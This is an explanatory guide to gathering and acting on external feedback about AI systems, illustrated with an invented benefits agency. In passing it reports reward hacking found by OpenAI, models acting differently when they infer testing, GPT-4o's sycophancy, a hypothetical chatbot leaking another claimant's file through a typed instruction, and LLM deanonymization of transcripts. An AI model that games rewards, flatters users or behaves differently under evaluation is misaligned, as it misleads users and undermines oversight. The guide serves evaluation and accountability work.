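# Collecting and acting on external feedback about AI systems: user research, problem reports, appeals and bug bounties

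## What external feedback is and which route suits which problem

External feedback is information about an AI system's flaws or effects from people outside the team that built or deployed it. A flaw is any behaviour that causes or could cause harm or error, including security holes. Feedback might be a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, a letter contesting a refused claim, a security researcher's write-up, or an interviewer's note that someone could not find the right button. Organisations collect it because their own tests miss things. They also owe people whom a system has wronged some recourse, meaning a way to get a faulty output or decision reviewed, corrected or compensated.

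In this invented example, a city benefits agency pays housing support and receives 20,000 claims a year. Its analysts built a model that scores each claim on how likely it is to meet the rules. A caseworker sees the score and signs the decision, and most low-scoring claims are refused. The agency's website also has a chatbot that answers questions about eligibility, documents and deadlines in about 3,000 conversations a week. A vendor supplies the chatbot's language model, so the agency can change its instructions and source documents but cannot retrain it. People who type into the chatbot are users. An affected person is anyone for whom an AI system's output has consequences, whether or not they use the system. A claimant who gets a low score is therefore an affected person, even if they never use either system or know that a model was involved.

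### Why testing inside the organisation misses faults

Before launch, the agency's staff would probably try the chatbot on a few hundred questions of their own and run the scoring model on old claims. These tests are worth doing, but they poorly predict what happens after launch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is true even at OpenAI, where the researchers work. Test suites cover too few of the ways people use a model. Testers favour prompts likely to provoke a failure, so the failure rate on a test is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

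Their remedy is to take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the bad replies. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. Looking back, the researchers concluded that an audit of the replayed replies would have caught "calculator hacking", a new kind of reward hacking, in GPT-5.1 before release. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

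Testing inside the organisation can improve, but its forecasts can still be far off. For GPT-5.4, the same method forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, and real traffic contained 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this 21-fold underestimate mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. The method also needs earlier traffic, which an agency launching its first chatbot does not have, though public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions. Because the method grades only transcripts, it cannot detect that a claimant believed a wrong deadline and lost two months' rent.

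Standard benchmarks can miss the same problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testing in only one language can also miss errors. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), all six models answered clinical questions competently in English. In another language, models below the leading tier made errors, and a substantial share of the wrong answers were fluent and confident. The study covers only 128 responses and one language pair, so it can't show how common this is, but it is reason enough for a city whose claimants speak several languages to test in all of them.

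Users sometimes find a fault before the developer does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people began posting examples of it praising conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop their medication. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, think luck played a part because the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects only a few hundred benefit claimants has neither of these features.

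### Who can see what

Users see the whole exchange and know what they were trying to do, so they are well placed to notice when an answer misses the point. But they do not know whether anyone else got the same answer. Dai and colleagues cite research in which people looking for harmful behaviour were unsure whether what they had found counted as harm, partly because they could not tell what others had experienced. Users also cannot report an error they do not recognise. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* points out that people who lack the knowledge to catch a wrong medical answer are also the most likely to ask the question. The same is true of wrong answers about appeal deadlines.

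People who are affected by the system but don't use it see its consequences, such as a refusal letter or a missing payment. They also know facts about their own lives that the agency's records get wrong. They can't see the score or other people's claims, and a feedback button inside the chatbot is no use to them.

Independent researchers can run tests that neither group has the time or skill for. They can send hundreds of nearly identical inputs, changing one detail each time, or search for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. But they rarely have the organisation's logs or learn what happened to real people afterwards. The agency's scoring model has no public interface, so outsiders cannot test it unless the agency gives them access.

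User research is the planned study of how people use and experience a system, with participants the organisation recruits. Watching them shows when they hesitate, misread something or give up, which people rarely report. Because the organisation chooses whom to invite, it can also reach people who never complain. Small studies often miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, twenty participants holding five conversations each have about a 10% chance of encountering it.

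Except in research with recruited participants, people choose whether to give feedback, which skews what is collected. Studies that Dai and colleagues review found that different groups often report different kinds of problem, and at different rates. At a workshop on monitoring AI systems held by NIST, the US standards body, one attendee complained that people either ignore automated pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). The number of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of how often a system fails, though complaints are much better evidence that a particular fault exists.

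### What NIST and Oregon ask for

NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) publishes a framework for managing AI risk, in which each provision carries the name of one of four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and a number. Four provisions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) matter most for external feedback:

- Govern 5.1: the organisation has policies and practices to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from people outside the team about possible effects on individuals and society.
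- Govern 5.2: the team has mechanisms for regularly building "adjudicated feedback" into the system's design and implementation. In other words, someone has weighed the feedback and ruled on it first.
- Measure 3.3: end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation works what it learns into its evaluation metrics.
- Manage 4.1: the plan for monitoring a system after launch includes ways to capture and evaluate users' input, together with appeal and override, incident response, recovery, change management and shutting the system down.

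A companion playbook suggests how to meet each provision. For Govern 5.1, NIST's *Govern* lists five mechanisms:

- recourse for faulty outputs, which includes appeals (an appeal is a request to review a decision about a particular person and reverse it if it is wrong);
- bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within published rules;
- human-centred design, which starts from the needs and circumstances of the people concerned and tests designs with them repeatedly;
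- user research;
- participation by communities that may suffer negative effects.

The same page advises organisations to consider feedback from the full range of intended users, including older people, people with disabilities and people with little internet access. It also warns against "participation washing", which means consulting people only for show.

For Measure 3.3, NIST's *Measure* suggests analysing the types, rates and results of appeals. The results give an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. *Measure* also suggests measuring how many people know that the feedback channel exists. This is easy to skip but important, because if the benefits agency gets no appeals from one district, its decisions there may be sound, or nobody there may know how to appeal.

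All of this is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* calls itself "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and lets organisations borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like, though any legal right of appeal still binds them. The four provisions set no deadline for a reply and no minimum staffing, so an organisation could claim to follow them with little more than a web form. According to the notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Anyone who cites provision numbers in a contract or policy should therefore note the version.

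The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), an attachment to the AI policy that took effect on 16 June 2026, sets a blunter test. Before continuing to use a system, its owner should be able to say that when a person flags a bad output, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system." An auditor can check this in an afternoon by asking for ten recent reports, the names of the people who read them, and one change that repeated reports brought about.

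The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026) requires agencies to identify a feedback mechanism for each proposed use of AI before they submit it for review. But the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) covers only state agencies' generative systems, which produce content, and agentic ones, which pursue goals with little human intervention. It excludes systems that rely only on statistics or machine learning. The policy doesn't apply to a city agency, and a state agency with the same two systems would have to identify a feedback mechanism for the chatbot but not for the scoring model, which can leave a person unable to pay their rent. Identifying a feedback mechanism before review is worthwhile for both systems.

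### From a report to a change

Every route needs the same six steps. In an invented example, a claimant reports that the chatbot told her she had 60 days to appeal a refusal, when the agency's rule allows 30.

1. Receive. Staff log the report with its date and the exact exchange, and acknowledge it.
2. Verify. Someone asks the chatbot the same question repeatedly and in different wordings. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one correct reply does not disprove the report.
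3. Decide. Staff judge how serious the fault is, how many people it may have reached and who has to act. Checking, grouping and ranking reports in this way is called triage. "No change" is a legitimate decision if someone writes down the reason.
4. Change. The agency corrects the document that the chatbot draws on or, if the fault lies in the model, takes it up with the vendor.
5. Check. Staff rerun a regression test, a stored test that shows whether a repaired fault has come back or a new one has appeared. Proving that the change helped people in real use takes more than that.
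6. Reply. The agency tells the claimant what it found and did, and warns others who may have relied on the wrong date.

NIST suggests keeping one database of reported errors, with dates, numbers of reports, severity and responses, and another of system changes, with the reason for each change and how the team tested it. An agency that links the two can look up the answer to the second half of Oregon's test.

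The fourth step depends on who controls the system. Dai and colleagues note that a developer can change its own model but can also quietly ignore the feedback it receives. An outside body knows little beyond the reports it receives and cannot change the system itself, though it can apply pressure through the press or the law. An organisation that bought the system is somewhere between the two. In one of their examples, a hospital system collects clinicians' reports about an AI note-taking product, passes them to the company that makes it, and can give its clinicians guidance on using it. The benefits agency is in the same position as the hospital system when it handles feedback about its chatbot, and in the same position as a developer when the feedback is about its scoring model.

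Correcting one person's case and changing the system are separate jobs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 claimants appeal to the agency in March and caseworkers reverse 12 refusals, 9 of them for seasonal workers whom the model scored low because their wages were uneven. Those nine get their money, but the model still marks down uneven wages in April, and seasonal workers who never appealed stay refused. To change the system, the analysts have to alter how the model treats uneven wages and then search old refusals for others refused for the same reason. That may take months, and the nine should not have to wait that long for their money.

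An institution may focus mainly on resolving individual reports or on finding patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues contrast this with VAERS, the US reporting system for side effects of vaccines, whose operators look for unusually frequent reports about a particular vaccine and treat no single report as the event of concern. Academics have since analysed the bureau's complaints together and found troubling patterns, so the data could have supported both uses. If the chatbot shows one claimant another claimant's file, the agency should act on the first verified report rather than wait for a pattern.

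### Matching the problem to the route

| Problem | At the invented agency | Where to start | What that route tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | The model gives a seasonal worker a low score and a caseworker refuses the claim | An appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision | People who never appeal |
| False statement | The chatbot gives 60 days to appeal; the rule is 30 | A report button beside the answer, then a correction to everyone who may have relied on it | Users who believed the answer |
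| Security hole | A typed instruction makes the chatbot reveal another claimant's file | A security contact or bug bounty with a safe harbour: a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules | Harm that involves no security breach |
| Group bias | The agency refuses seasonal workers far more often than equally eligible people with steady wages | Pooled appeals, talks with community groups, or a bias bounty: a bounty or prize contest for finding unfair or discriminatory behaviour | Groups too small or too wary to show up |
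| Confusing screen | Claimants read "pending" as "approved" | User research with recruited participants | Rare faults, and effects that appear months later |

Group bias is the hardest of these to catch, because nobody can see it from a single case. For example, clinicians working from individual cases first noticed that heart inflammation seemed common overall after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was largely confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by demographic group from the start would have revealed this sooner. The agency therefore needs to record a few facts about each appellant, such as type of work and preferred language. Otherwise, it could not tell that nine reversals all involved seasonal workers.

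One event may also need two routes. A claimant who missed the deadline because she trusted the chatbot needs its false statement corrected and her late appeal heard, but she is unlikely to know who handles each. Specialists can be unsure too. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop attendee who still found it unclear where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional security hole. The agency should therefore take all feedback through a single public entry point and sort it itself, and staff on each route should forward reports that belong elsewhere. A wrong deadline reported to the bug bounty may not qualify for payment, but it still needs to be fixed.

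## Studying users and affected people before and after release

An organisation can begin user research before its system has harmed anyone, while the design is still cheap to change.

The usual framework for this work is ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design. Its second edition, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), is written for people who manage design work, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. According to SIST's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), the Slovenian edition, the standard gives an overview of activities but does not cover methods in detail, so a team that follows it still has to choose its methods.

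### The design cycle

*ISO-9241-210*, a short online summary by driftsys, lists four activities: understanding the context of use, specifying user requirements, producing design solutions, and evaluating them against the requirements. A team repeats these activities until the design meets the requirements. The cycle for the invented benefits agency's chatbot might run as follows.

1. **Context of use.** Researchers find out who will use the chatbot, for what, where and on what equipment. The standard counts other stakeholders as well as users, so the list includes claimants who never open the chatbot and the charity volunteers who fill in forms for them.
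2. **Requirements.** The team turns what it learned into statements that a test could prove false. "The chatbot is helpful" cannot fail a test. "Nine in ten claimants who ask about a refusal can afterwards state the correct deadline" can. An AI system also needs requirements for its errors, such as which kind is worse and what a person can do after one.
3. **Design solutions.** Designers start with sketches and rough prototypes, which they can throw away without regret.
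4. **Evaluation.** People from the intended groups try the design, and the team compares the results with the requirements. The standard includes long-term monitoring here, so evaluation continues after release.

A failed evaluation can send the team back to any earlier step. Suppose claimants read the correct 30-day deadline but count from the day the letter arrived, although the 30 days start on the date printed on it. Rewording the chatbot's answer may help, but the team has also learned more about the context of use. Claimants have the letter in front of them and don't realize that the printed date matters, so the letter needs changing too.

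If a chatbot is built on a vendor's model, the agency should also repeat part of the evaluation after each vendor update, because an update can change the chatbot's answers even when the agency has changed nothing.

### Methods for learning what people need

Interviews are better at revealing people's reasons, fears and vocabulary than what they do. In a study of 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaborating with them and 35% as doing tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of real conversations with Claude, the company's model, the split was 47% to 49%. Faulty self-description is only one possible explanation, because the samples differed and people may rework an answer after the chat ends. Still, interviewers learn more by asking about a specific recent event ("tell me about the last letter you got from us") than about general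 habits ("how do you usually deal with letters?").

Field observation means watching people where they normally work or live, often while asking them questions. At the agency, a researcher might sit beside caseworkers for a few days and notice that some read the model's score first and then look through the file for reasons to agree with it. Few caseworkers would report this in an interview, because few would know they were doing it. Observation is slow and covers only a few sites, and people may behave better while someone watches. Researchers who visit for a few days will also probably miss a fault that occurs once a month.

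### Methods for trying out a design

Before building an AI system, a team can run a Wizard of Oz test, in which participants type into what looks like a chatbot and a hidden staff member writes the replies. The test shows what people ask, how they phrase it and whether they want the service. It is a poor guide to the finished system's errors, because a human understands garbled questions better than many chatbots do and makes different mistakes.

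The method saves less effort than it once did because a working chatbot now takes little time to build. Its remaining advantage is control, since the hidden operator can give every participant the same wrong deadline at the same point and the researchers can count how many notice. The researchers must tell participants the truth before they leave, and should use made-up claims so that nobody acts on the error.

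In a usability test, participants attempt set tasks with a prototype or the live system while a researcher watches, often asking them to think aloud. This is how the agency would learn that claimants read "pending" as "approved". Such a test lasts perhaps an hour, and the result doesn't affect whether participants can pay their rent, so it reveals little about trust that builds over months or how people act when frightened.

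### Methods for after release

In a diary study, participants record what happens to them over days or weeks. For the benefits agency, this is the best way to see delayed effects, since a claimant may get a wrong answer in March, miss a deadline in April and fall behind on rent in May. But participants forget entries or drop out, and those in the most trouble probably drop out first. Keeping a diary can also make people more careful.

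Surveys can estimate how common something is if the sample is drawn from a list that covers everyone affected. A pop-up in the chatbot reaches only people who use it, so the agency should sample from the register of claims, which also includes people who never used the chatbot. Respondents cannot report errors they did not notice, so asking "was the answer accurate?" will miss those errors. The survey can instead ask a knowledge question, such as "how many days do you have to appeal?", and count the answers other than 30 to find how many people hold a false belief.

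An A/B test randomly gives some people one version and the rest another, then compares the results. It is the only one of the seven methods that can show a change caused a difference, but only in the outcome the team chose to measure. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, looked favourable. An A/B test also needs a lot of traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of conversations end with the claimant believing a wrong deadline, and the agency hopes a new layout will cut this to 4%. The agency would need about 6,700 conversations with each version, or four and a half weeks of all its traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need to assign versions by person rather than by conversation, because the same person may have several conversations.

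The agency should not run an A/B test on refusals, because random assignment would then affect whether someone could pay their rent. It can run a new scoring model alongside the old one, without using the new scores to decide claims, and have caseworkers review the claims on which the two models disagree.

### What AI makes harder

*Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design* (Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2020) attributes designers' difficulties to uncertainty about what an AI system can do and the complexity of its outputs. Both make ordinary user research less reliable.

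A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so the people testing a new layout may happen to get better answers, which makes the layout look better than it is. A team comparing layouts should therefore show everyone the same stored answers. To find out how well the whole system works, the team has to let the answers vary, collect many more transcripts and save them all.

Serious faults may also be too rare to appear in a study of any practical size. Replaying stored conversations through a new model, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, can cover far more cases than a laboratory test. User research can then focus on what people do after receiving a bad answer. The agency can show participants a dozen wrong answers from its own tests, without waiting for the chatbot to repeat them.

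The hardest problem is that people often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If a claimant leaves a usability test satisfied but wrongly believing she has 60 days to appeal, most of the usual measures would count the session as a success. Someone who knows the rules therefore has to grade the answers, and researchers have to check what participants now believe. Satisfaction scores are still worth collecting, but they don't show whether the answers were correct.

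### How many participants a study needs

Suppose each participant has a probability *p* of meeting a problem, independently of the others. The chance that a given participant misses it is 1−*p*, and the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1−*p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one meets it is therefore

1−(1−*p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.31 and five participants, this is 1−0.69^5, or 84%. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, used that 31% as the average across many projects, and the resulting curve made five the customary size of a usability test. For rarer problems, the numbers are very different:

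| Share of users who meet the problem | Chance that 5 people show it | Chance that 20 people show it | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | 9 |
| 16% | 58% | 97% | 18 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2,995 |

The formula also shows that if 20 people use the chatbot and none encounters a particular fault, the fault could still affect up to about 14% of users, at the usual 95% confidence level.

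The formula assumes that a single *p* can stand for all problems. If half of a system's problems each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%, the average is still 31%, but five participants would on average reveal only 54% of the problems. They would find nearly all the common ones and hardly any of the rare ones.

The formula also assumes that participants resemble the people who will use the system. Suppose one claimant in ten reads the site in translation, and a fault affects all of these claimants and nobody else. Five participants chosen at random have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If the agency deliberately recruits even one, it will see the fault.

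Finally, the formula assumes that every problem a participant meets is noticed, which is often untrue with AI. If 31% of participants get a wrong answer but only a quarter of those cases show any visible sign of trouble, the effective *p* is about 8%, and the chance that five people reveal the problem falls from 84% to 33%. Having an expert grade the transcripts raises that chance without recruiting more participants.

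Researchers have argued about the five-user rule for decades. Lewis (1994), in *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies*, measured an average *p* of 0.16 in tests of office software, which doubles the number of people needed to find 80% of the problems. Lewis also found that severe problems were no more likely than minor ones to appear early. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the known problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. These figures slightly overstate how well small tests work, because a problem that none of the 60 met does not count as known. *Cool stuff and UX resources*, a newsletter from the consultancy Human Factors International, describes a test of an online music shop in which five users exposed 35%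 of the problems. After 18 users, the researchers were still finding serious problems and had uncovered fewer than half of an estimated 600.

Nielsen's argument was narrower than the slogan it inspired. He recommended spending a budget for 15 participants on three rounds of five, with repairs between rounds, and adding participants where a product has distinct groups of users. This is sensible advice for finding common faults in a screen layout, but the agency can't conclude from such small tests that a chatbot rarely states a wrong deadline.

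### Microsoft's guidelines and the evidence for them

A team can look for some familiar problems without recruiting anyone. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) lists 18 rules for this purpose, grouped by whether they apply at first use, during an interaction, when the system is wrong, or over time. They include making clear how well the system performs, making the system easy to correct, and letting users give feedback during ordinary use.

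The Microsoft researchers began with more than 168 candidate rules from industry sources, articles and academic literature, and merged them into 18. To check whether the rules were clear and applied widely, they had 49 design practitioners look for examples of each rule being followed or broken in 20 popular products. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compares the rules with guidelines from Google and Apple and finds that only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its set.

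The exercise with practitioners showed that designers could understand and apply the guidelines. A later paper, *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021), describes 18 experiments, one for each guideline, that tested whether products that follow the guidelines are better for users. Each of the 1,043 participants read short descriptions of two versions of a product, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. Some participants read about an AI that performed well and others about one that performed less well. In the 16 experiments that the paper counts as successful, people generally rated the version that followed the guideline as more useful. The AI's performance substantially changed this effect for only one guideline, on learning from users' behaviour.

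These are opinions about products that participants had only read about. Experiments with working systems give a more mixed picture. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an assistant that spotted meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. Preparing people for its mistakes made them significantly more willing to accept it. That supports the rule about making clear how well a system works, although maximising acceptance of a system that is wrong half the time is a doubtful goal.

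Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested an idea close to another of the guidelines, that a system should make clear why it did what it did. People worked with an AI on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, with or without explanations of its recommendations. The explanations did not improve the combined results of person and AI, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

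If the benefits agency showed caseworkers the reasons for a low score, it would satisfy the guideline and probably please the caseworkers, but it might also lead them to refuse more eligible people. The guidelines are a good checklist for finding obvious omissions, but when a decision about a person depends on the design, the agency should measure the decisions.

### Getting findings to the people who build the model

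A finding leads to change only if it reaches someone who can act on it, in a form they can use. In conventional software, a designer specifies the interface and an engineer builds it, and neither needs to know much about the other's work. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Separation-of-Concerns Problems in Collaborative Design of Human-AI Systems through Leaky Abstractions*, argue that this division fails for AI because users' needs have to shape the training data and the model as well as the interface. They interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations, including user researchers, AI engineers and managers. The teams that managed to work together had improvised ways to share low-level details that each side would normally keep to itself.

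Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* and found similar problems. Requirements were one of the three main points at which model builders had to work with everyone else, and most of the difficulties were with communication, documentation, engineering and process.

In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers and product managers who used Google's *People + AI Guidebook*. Many used it to teach colleagues and to give different professions a common vocabulary, which its designers may not have planned. The interviewees also wanted more help at the start, when a team is deciding what problem to solve and whether AI suits it.

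All three studies rely on practitioners' accounts of their own workplaces, and none measured whether one way of presenting a finding leads to more changes than another. They do suggest why a slide reading "seasonal workers find the process unfair" tends not to lead to changes, since an analyst at the agency can't work out from it what to change. She could act on six anonymised claims from seasonal workers if they came with the score each one received, the decision an experienced caseworker would have made, and a note that all six involve uneven monthly wages. She could also keep the claims as regression tests.

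### Interviews conducted by AI

Researchers have had to choose between interviewing a few people in depth and many people briefly, because each interview takes up a trained person's time. Several organisations now have language models conduct the interviews. The largest published examples come from Anthropic, which uses a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. Researchers set the goals and edit an interview plan that Claude drafts. Claude then interviews each participant by text, adapting its follow-up questions to the replies. Afterwards, Claude sorts the transcripts by theme and picks out quotations, and researchers check and interpret the results.

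In its first test, in December 2025, the tool interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs for 10 to 15 minutes each. Nearly all (97.6%) rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. However, they came from platforms where people do small online tasks for pay, and they knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI.

The next study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, was far larger. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. The follow-up questions seem to have drawn out answers that a survey with fixed answers would have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible for them, they talked about time with their families.

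A sample of that size keeps random error well under one percentage point but doesn't reduce bias. Everyone interviewed was a Claude user who had chosen to take part. Anthropic also points out that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive. Claude asked the questions, sorted the answers and chose the quotations, so a misunderstanding at one stage could easily go uncorrected at the next. An organisation that copies the method should have people code a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's categories.

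Later studies have begun to follow people over time. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a monthly survey of AI's economic effects that runs through the same tool. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, reports that people's wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again about six months later. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company also compared their answers with records of their actual use, which partly makes up for the weakness of self-description. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that the returning participants' average rating of their own capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12, and that the fall among 18- to 24-year-olds was about three times as large. The study had no comparison group of similar people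 who did not use AI, so it cannot show whether AI caused the decline, and the 624 may differ from those who did not answer again.

Whether a model interviews as well as a person is still largely untested. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to a text interview with either a trained non-expert or a small AI model running on the researchers' own computer. In the 41 interviews they analysed, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text per interview. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. On the first day the AI repeated itself and in one interview produced long irrelevant passages, so the team discarded four interviews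 and revised the system.

*AInterviewer* (2026), which presents the software used in that experiment, attributes the AI's collecting more text to the time humans need to compose and type questions. A human interviewer speaking aloud would not be slowed in this way. The paper calls the results promising but says they are not evidence that AI can replace expert interviewers. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats its trial of voice interviews as evidence that the procedure could be carried out and that participants accepted it. It leaves open whether the transcripts were accurate or the answers as rich as a human interviewer would get.

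Privacy is a more immediate worry. Anthropic removed identifying details from its first 1,250 transcripts and published them with the participants' consent. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, then used language models with web search to identify some of the scientists interviewed and recover some of the removed details. A benefit claimant's account of an illness, an eviction and a former employer could be just as identifiable. The agency should keep such transcripts private and tell claimants before the interview who will read them and that refusing to take part will not affect their claim.

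Anthropic states in general terms that the findings "help shape how we build Claude". The most specific product change it has linked to interviews is a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude and lets them set quiet hours or reminders to take a break. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) explains that a common theme in "our interviews with users" was wanting to understand how AI could fit into daily life, but it does not specify whether Claude or a person conducted those interviews, or how many people raised the theme. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes in detail how the company found sycophancy in relationship advice and trained newer models to reduce it, but that finding came from analysing conversations rather than interviews. AI-run interviews can collect a great deal of material quickly, but there is little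 public evidence that this material has improved a product.

### People who are affected but never use the system

A study of a product's users, however large, leaves out everyone else the product affects. The agency has to find these people through its claims records and through advice charities, tenants' groups and community organisations. It also has to pay them for their time and meet them at hours and in languages that suit them.

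Affected people may raise concerns that go beyond the design of the model. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops on algorithms in child welfare for *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019). The 83 participants included families involved with the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Much of their discomfort with algorithmic decisions came from distrust of the system itself. Researchers who tested only the wording of a score's explanation would have missed this distrust, and improving the wording would not have removed it.

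Research of this kind leaves every decision with the organisation, whereas participation in the stronger sense gives affected people some say in what it builds. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that much so-called participation is "participation washing", which NIST also warns against. People label data or supply corrections without pay or recognition, or they attend a consultation after the important choices have been made, and the organisation then cites their involvement as proof that the system is fair. Arnstein (1969) made a similar objection in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranked public involvement in eight steps, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, as a form of tokenism.

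Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) offered some evidence for the charge in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They reviewed published projects, interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners, and found that most participation was consultation on fairly narrow matters. Participants seldom had a say in whether to build the system.

The best reply to the critics is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a project in which participants did have power. The team worked with a non-profit that carries surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a small model of their own view of who should get a delivery. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings as votes. Participants felt that the models represented their beliefs, and allocations were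 fairer than before. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making these decisions.

That example does not transfer easily to a benefits agency. The food service could choose its own priorities, but the law fixes who is entitled to housing support, and claimants cannot vote to change it. Critics could also fairly object that a panel of a dozen people doesn't represent thousands, and that long-serving members come to think like insiders. Claimants could still help decide which groups the agency checks for wrong refusals, which documents it requires, whether caseworkers see the score before or after reading the file, and whether the agency should use a scoring model at all.

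An agency can make participation washing, or consulting people only for show, harder by publishing which decisions are open to change before a panel first meets. It should then publish each of the panel's recommendations with a dated response. For example, if a panel of 12 claimants asked the agency to hide an AI system's score until the caseworker had read the file, the agency would have to make the change or explain in writing why it wouldn't. Anyone could then check the published list to see whether the panel's recommendations had changed anything. If they have changed nothing after a year, the panel is probably there for show.

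## Collecting ratings and problem reports inside the product

A reporting channel inside the product lets people report a faulty answer while they can still see it, and the system can attach an exact copy. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no way to give feedback on those features. The team, from a Californian research institute and eBay, also had 24 eBay employees assess existing designs and watched 13 eBay customers try a prototype. Their findings are unusually detailed, but all 13 customers were at least 36, and people may treat a shopping assistant differently from a chatbot whose answers affect their rent.

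### The button, the rating and the categories

All 13 customers noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons placed directly below the answer, but some did not notice icons laid over an image. Buttons are harder to find when they are inside a menu or appear only when the user hovers a mouse or holds down a finger. Some products had no feedback option in their phone version. That would be a serious defect for a benefits agency, because some claimants have only a phone.

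Customers mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. They were unsure what a five-star rating should cover, and some wondered how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down. But when the researchers described a serious harm or a technical fault, some customers thought the thumbs were only a vote, so they searched the menus or expected to tell the chatbot itself. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend adding a separate "Report a problem" option. At the invented benefits agency, both should open the same form, and the chatbot should offer a link to it whenever someone types that an answer is wrong.

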